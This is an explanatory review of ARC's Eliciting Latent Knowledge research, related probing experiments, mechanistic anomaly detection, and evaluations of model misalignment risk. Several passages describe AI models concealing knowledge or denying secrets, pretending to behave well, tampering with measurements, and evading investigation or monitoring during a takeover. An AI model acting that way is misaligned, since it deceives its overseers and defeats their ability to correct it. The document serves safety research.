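*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested a method close to ARC's baseline and methods that use no labels. Many of these methods train a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations and so acts as a very simple reporter. The researchers trained the baseline-like probe on easy statements about which of two numbers is larger, then tested it on harder material. They used Llama 3.1 models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters.

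In one test, each school maths problem came with a right and a wrong solution, and the prompt said that a character agreed with one of them, chosen at random. A probe that followed the character's opinion would resemble a human simulator. In another test, the methods had to judge public statements for either factual accuracy or political leaning, depending on the prompt. Most picked up political leaning even when the prompt asked about accuracy. Other tests used training data with few or no wrong examples, or mixed maths problems with political opinions that have no correct answer. No method reliably did well on any of these challenges. Combining several probes, or combining easy labels with unsupervised training, helped only partly.

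These failures support ARC's doubt that easy labels are enough. However, they differ from the case where a predictor uses concepts people lack. People can check school maths, and the methods seem to have failed because another feature was more prominent than truth.

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) comes closer to ARC's case because one of its tasks is guessing a blogger's gender from their writing, which models do far better than people. The researchers used no human labels. They searched for a set of answers that was logically consistent and that the model could predict from one another. They could score the answers because the blog collection records each author's gender. Neither prompting with weak human labels nor ordinary commercial training brought out the model's full ability.

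This is evidence that imitating weak supervisors can hide a model's latent knowledge, but it involves gender, a concept that people and language models share. The same method did no better than chance when the researchers secretly preferred poems that mentioned the sun, a preference the model could not have inferred.

In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt and Cywiński (2026) studied censored Chinese language models that conceal facts, because models trained to lie may not resemble naturally dishonest ones. The models answered truthfully more often when the researchers left out the usual chat formatting, put example answers in the prompt, or trained the models on general examples of honesty. The best techniques also worked on larger models, including DeepSeek-R1. Asking a censored model to judge its own answers detected lies nearly as well as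 using an uncensored model.

*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) trained models to use a secret word, a secret instruction or the user's gender while denying any knowledge of it, then used another language model to try to discover the secret. In both projects the model has knowledge it doesn't report, but the researchers can check the facts, and both they and the model can put them into words, so the experiments test concealment more than the translation of a model's knowledge into human terms.

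*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* addresses predictable errors in feedback. It reports training a 7-billion-parameter model to judge a user's answers to one-digit addition problems. The model earned a reward of 1 for rejecting a wrong answer and *s* for accepting it, where *s* varied between 0.5 and 1.5. If *s* is spread evenly over that range, both choices earn 1 on average, so the reward doesn't favor rejecting wrong answers for a model that can't see *s*.

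The researchers told some models how suggestible the evaluator was in each training example, then tested them with the description of an evaluator who was not suggestible at all. Accuracy averaged 73.8%, compared with 51.5% for models trained without these descriptions. But in three of the nine runs, the model kept the original model's habit of agreeing with the user. The result suggests that describing the flaws in feedback can help a model avoid copying them. It is weak evidence about ELK, because anyone can check a one-digit sum, and ARC's hardest cases involve flaws that nobody knows how to describe.

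### Earlier experiments

The probing methods in these tests go back to contrast-consistent search, which Collin Burns and colleagues introduced in 2022. It trains a probe on pairs of contradictory statements, without being told which is true. If the probe gives them probabilities *p* and *q*, its loss is

> (p + q − 1)² + min(p, q)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, and the second is small when the probe is confident. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25. Canavan and colleagues write that the method did better across ten language data sets than simply asking the model.

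But contradictory statements can differ in more than their truth. If a character in the prompt agrees with one of them, a probe that detects the character's opinion can have as low a loss as one that detects truth. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues showed in 2023 that contrast-consistent search can find such features instead of truth. This is a small version of ARC's problem, since two probes fit the training objective and something other than the objective determines which one training finds.

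Alex Mallen and colleagues built "quirky" language models that made systematic errors whenever the name Bob appeared in the prompt. Probes of the middle layers still usually recovered the right answer, including on questions harder than those used to train the probes. This result is encouraging for the baseline strategy, but the researchers had trained the errors into models that could already answer correctly, and the researchers could check the answers themselves.

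Fabien Roger and colleagues came closest to the SmartVault's set-up with their work on measurement tampering. Their models predicted several measurements, and the task was to tell whether a good outcome had happened or something had tampered with the measurements. Their techniques beat simple baselines on most of the data sets but left considerable room for improvement. The data sets were artificial, so the researchers knew about every case of tampering.

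OpenAI's 2023 experiments on weak-to-strong generalisation used small models as stand-ins for human supervisors and trained larger models on their labels. According to *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, the larger models avoided some but not all of their supervisors' errors. They did better if they first received unsupervised training related to the task, perhaps because this made the right concept more prominent. The larger models fell between a perfect simulator of the supervisor, which would have copied every error, and a perfect translator, which would have copied none. However, people already knew the answers to these tasks, and the models had probably learned the relevant concepts from human writing.

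## What the worst-case rule gains and costs

Experiments can show how often a method works on today's models, but ARC wanted methods that would work on future models too. Christiano also had practical reasons for starting with the worst case.

### Why ARC starts with the worst case

Christiano wrote in *My research methodology* that it is often easier to think of one story in which a method fails than to work out how the method behaves in practice. Researchers can therefore try out and discard ideas much faster on paper than in code. They can also work with toy cases, because a method that must work in every case must also work in a vault with only three variables. They can study how future models might fail without knowing what those models will look like or how soon they will arrive.

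ARC feared that a method that works now might fail soon after AI passes human level. For example, if extra cameras kept the SmartVault safe, Christiano and colleagues would consider that "at best an empirical contingency". They also thought it dangerous for owners to need ever more sensors to protect the diamond from their own AI.

Christiano expected to learn something even if every method failed. Researchers could then try to merge these failure stories into one hard case, a simple situation in which misalignment seems inevitable. He called this a second kind of "victory condition", because it might reveal what any working method has to assume about the real world. Ontology mismatch is arguably such a case.

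He estimated a 25–50% chance of finding a method with no plausible story of failure, partly because researchers in mathematics and theoretical computer science surprisingly often either solve a problem or find out why they can't. The comparison is shaky because ARC's problem has no precise statement.

Christiano also thought theory had perhaps a 50% chance of yielding no big insights, in which case only empirical work would matter. He therefore wanted theoretical and applied work to run in parallel. Even if theory succeeded, he expected the applied work to be orders of magnitude larger. For instance, a theorist might show that an aligned AI costs only a limited amount more to train, but researchers would need experiments to find out whether it costs 1.01 times as much or 101 times.

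### Ranking methods by how much they help

Akash Wasil, who took part in ARC's contest, thought the builder-breaker format was an excellent way to learn about alignment. In a 2023 review under ARC's announcement of the ELK report, Wasil recalled weekend retreats about the problem and guessed that at least 100 people, and quite plausibly 500, had engaged with it.

Wasil found it strange to drop a proposal because of a single counterexample. If the aim is to reduce the risk of catastrophe as much as possible, researchers could rank proposals by their estimated benefit, such as a 2% increase in the chance of getting the direct translator. Wasil also asked what ARC would do if it still had no worst-case solution and believed artificial general intelligence was two years away.

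Holden Karnofsky asked ARC which of its penalties would probably help. Christiano replied that ARC's method was poorly suited to answering this. A counterexample doesn't show how often a penalty would fail. For example, the breaker's story of a thief who steals the diamond only if nobody can find out defeats the penalty on variables that the predictor computes late, but it doesn't show whether 1% or 90% of real predictors would compute things in that order. ARC might therefore reject both a penalty that works nearly every time and one that almost never does.

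Christiano also defended combining methods. How much this helps depends on whether they fail in the same situations. Suppose a vault has three detectors, each of which misses 20% of tampering:

| Why the detectors miss tampering | Share that all three miss |
|---|---|
| Each fails independently | 0.8% |
| One trick, used in 10% of cases, fools them all; otherwise each misses 1 case in 9 independently | 10.1% |
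| All fail in exactly the same cases | 20% |

In the middle row, the owner could add a hundred more detectors with the same weakness and still miss 10% of tampering.

ARC's stories are useful even to someone who prefers to think in probabilities. If two methods fail in the same story, they share at least one cause of failure, so combining them will help less than their separate success rates suggest.

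These percentages also assume that tampering plans turn up at random, but the SmartVault searches for plans with attractive results. If it evaluates 1,000 tampering plans and the detectors fail independently, about eight plans will get past all three detectors. If one of those eight produces the best-looking video, the search will choose it. A low average failure rate offers little protection when the search favours plans that fool the detectors, which is a good reason to want at least one method with no known way to fail.

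### Making the problem easier

Another option is to change the predictor, the AI that the reporter has to interpret. Quintin Pope suggested training predictors to be more interpretable. ARC's rule excludes this as uncompetitive unless someone shows that the predictor's performance would not suffer.

This part of the rule is a worst-case assumption about people, namely that no law, agreement or shared caution will stop developers from taking the more capable option. That may be prudent, but it means ARC's test rules out some methods that would work well if developers accepted a modest loss of performance.

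The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest organisations working on AI risk, disagreed with ARC for a more pessimistic reason. According to Ajeya Cotra, a co-author of the ELK report, people at MIRI doubted that a worst-case solution exists and preferred to make the problem easier in practice. If they are right, searching for a method that works in every story takes time away from finding ways to avoid the worst situations. But researchers would still need to know which situations to avoid, and ARC's stories could help identify them.

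### ARC's later work

ARC estimated about a 50% chance that a worst-case solution existed and a 25% chance of major progress within a year. In the introduction to the ELK report, Christiano and colleagues were also optimistic that by the end of 2022 they would make significant progress towards either a solution or a clear sense of why the problem is hard.

No solution came, and another reviewer wrote under ARC's announcement that, as far as they knew, ELK was still an open problem. A missed 25% forecast is weak evidence about ARC's judgement. It is also hard to tell whether the hope for a clearer sense of the problem was met, since ARC had already identified ontology mismatch as the core difficulty in 2021.

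ARC then shifted from training a reporter to explaining the predictor. Suppose a computer could find a mathematical explanation of why the camera normally shows the diamond, and that explanation involved a real diamond in front of a working lens. If a new plan also leads to a picture of the diamond, but the usual explanation doesn't account for it, something else must be producing the picture. The owners could reject the plan without finding "diamond" among the predictor's concepts. ARC calls this mechanistic anomaly detection.

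The same kind of explanation could help to estimate the risk of rare failures. If a model causes a catastrophe in one task out of a million, a developer who runs 10,000 random tests has a 99% chance of seeing nothing wrong. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), a researcher at ARC describes a plan to avoid this problem:

1. Monitor training and record structure as it forms in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts.
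2. Use that structure to improve an estimator, a program that calculates how the model will behave without relying on examples of its behaviour.
3. Estimate how often the model would cause a catastrophe.
4. Train the model until the estimate is acceptably low.

The estimator must never assume that unexamined behaviour resembles examined behaviour. The ARC researcher illustrates this with the numbers up to about a billion. Each scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if odd, and the task is to estimate the average score. Suppose somebody checks 1,000 numbers and their scores add up to 40. Ordinary sampling would put the average at 40 divided by 1,000, or 0.04. ARC's estimator presumes that +1 and −1 are equally likely and that one number's score is no evidence about another's. The unchecked numbers therefore add nothing to the estimated total, and the estimated average is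 40 divided by a billion, or practically zero, which is much closer to the truth.

The presumption could be wrong. ARC bets that whenever such an estimate fails badly, there is a reason for the failure that someone could give the estimator as advice.

For one simple type of network with random weights, ARC has an algorithm that estimates the average output more efficiently than sampling does. But the algorithm's accuracy is measured as an average over random weights, and trained weights are far from random. ARC needs to identify the structure that training adds, and the researcher writes that ARC does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this kind.

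Worst-case thinking still shapes ARC's plan. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can efficiently learn anything from its code except its output for each input. If a network's weights were scrambled like this, studying the finished network would be hopeless, so ARC plans to watch the structure form during training. Someone concerned only with likely networks might have ignored this possibility.

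ARC does allow sampling to estimate facts about the outside world, such as how often people ask a chatbot for help with homework. It reasons that training may have shaped the model to fool people, whereas nothing has shaped the outside world to do so.

Mechanistic anomaly detection, the part of the programme closest to ELK, has made the least progress. According to the same ARC researcher, nobody has turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and it is "mostly on the back burner".

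A researcher who left ARC in early 2025 doubted that the larger plan could work. One difficulty is deciding what needs an explanation. The language model GPT-2 follows "Barack" with "Obama" because its training data did, and nothing inside the model explains why a man of that name became famous, so an explanation of the model can treat the pairing as a brute fact. But if "the model behaves well when people ask it to" is also treated as a brute fact, the explanation could miss that the model is only pretending.

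The search for explanations might also find irrelevant ones first. A model could have learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without having learned about gravity. A program rewarded for good explanations might then work out Newton's theory before it found the model's deception.

Christiano has since replied that ARC's plan is now clearer. ARC expects to explain everything in a purely computational setting, such as a chess program playing another program, and to take only facts about outside data as given. It prefers those facts to be simple, and "the model always behaves well" is a very complicated one. This reply answers part of the objection by committing ARC to explain more, so a failure will be harder to excuse.

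In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano, who has come back as executive director, describes two bets. He thinks it very likely that everything a computer does has a good explanation. He puts the odds below 50% that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the behaviour. In the comments, he writes that ARC can't yet explain even the simplest networks to its own standard.

Success also wouldn't completely solve ELK. Christiano imagines asking the estimator how likely it is that an investigation of some incident would find something horribly wrong. The estimated probability should rise sharply when an AI tries to take over, unless the AI has made sure that no investigation would notice, which is the same problem SmartVault has with its camera. People could instead ask what they would find if they shut down every AI and investigated at the most revealing moment. He thinks answering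 such questions would achieve most of what ARC wants, but calls the approach "far from bulletproof".

### Evidence about current models

While ARC works on explanations, developers have to judge their models with the evidence they have. The misalignment section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) relies on claims about likelihood. One is that the models are "very unlikely" to have severe misalignment that affects their behaviour in general without Anthropic knowing about it. Anthropic supports this claim with its experience of earlier models, experiments with training designed to be adversarial, the way it trained the models in question, and an alignment assessment of those models. It thinks two of these four arguments show only that such misalignment is "somewhat unlikely".

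As with the three detectors, the strength of the combined argument depends on whether its parts could fail together. Anthropic says models might recognise tests more often than it believes, which could make its assessments of both earlier and current models too favourable. It also warns that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow, which is close to ARC's reason for distrusting methods that work today.

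METR, an evaluation group that began as part of ARC, examined the argument in October 2026 in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm was probably low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities. It put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". It was also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

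The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. That version included examples missing from the public one, and they led Jurkovic and colleagues to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but it made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions.

The review shows that average-case evidence can support a useful judgement about present models, something ARC's methods can't yet do. But if the risk is low mainly because the models are limited, that judgement will become less reassuring as they improve.

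### When little time remains

Christiano's recent writing partly answers Wasil's question about what ARC would do if time were short. In *Returning to ARC*, he presents ARC's research as a backup plan. He gives a 20–30% chance that existing methods of alignment and control will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman, meaning that people could no longer get competitive work from an AI without it taking over. He expects many of these methods to share causes of failure. For example, monitoring and control could both stop working once people can't recognise malicious behaviour even when somebody points it out.

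In that case, Christiano expects that efforts to buy time would gain months or years, probably not decades. People would be busy with immediate threats, and AI might still be bad at conceptual research. He therefore wants to develop an alternative in advance. AI is already speeding up this work. ARC's researchers use it extensively, and the organisation is hiring someone to automate as much of its technical work as possible.

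He also judges ARC's research by roughly the measure that Wasil proposed. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. Including smaller benefits, he estimates that its work over the next few years might reduce the risk of an AI takeover from, say, 20% to 19.6%. His earlier estimate of 25–50% was for finding a method that looks sound on paper, with no deadline, so it is not directly comparable with the 10%.

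This estimate suggests that the worst-case rule is better for testing whether a method succeeds than for deciding which methods deserve any work. A researcher can require a method to work in every plausible scenario and still use ordinary probabilities to decide whether to spend years looking for such a method.

Other work might still be a better choice on those terms. Christiano writes that one of the main arguments against a project like ARC is that developers could push existing methods much harder. He thinks an AI might take over because developers apply those methods badly, even where the methods could work in principle. One commenter doubted that any alignment technique now in use had a chance of working on much more capable systems. If that is right, a backup would be more valuable. Christiano thinks that if ARC's approach is going to fail, there is a significant chance ARC will find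 out within 6 to 12 months.
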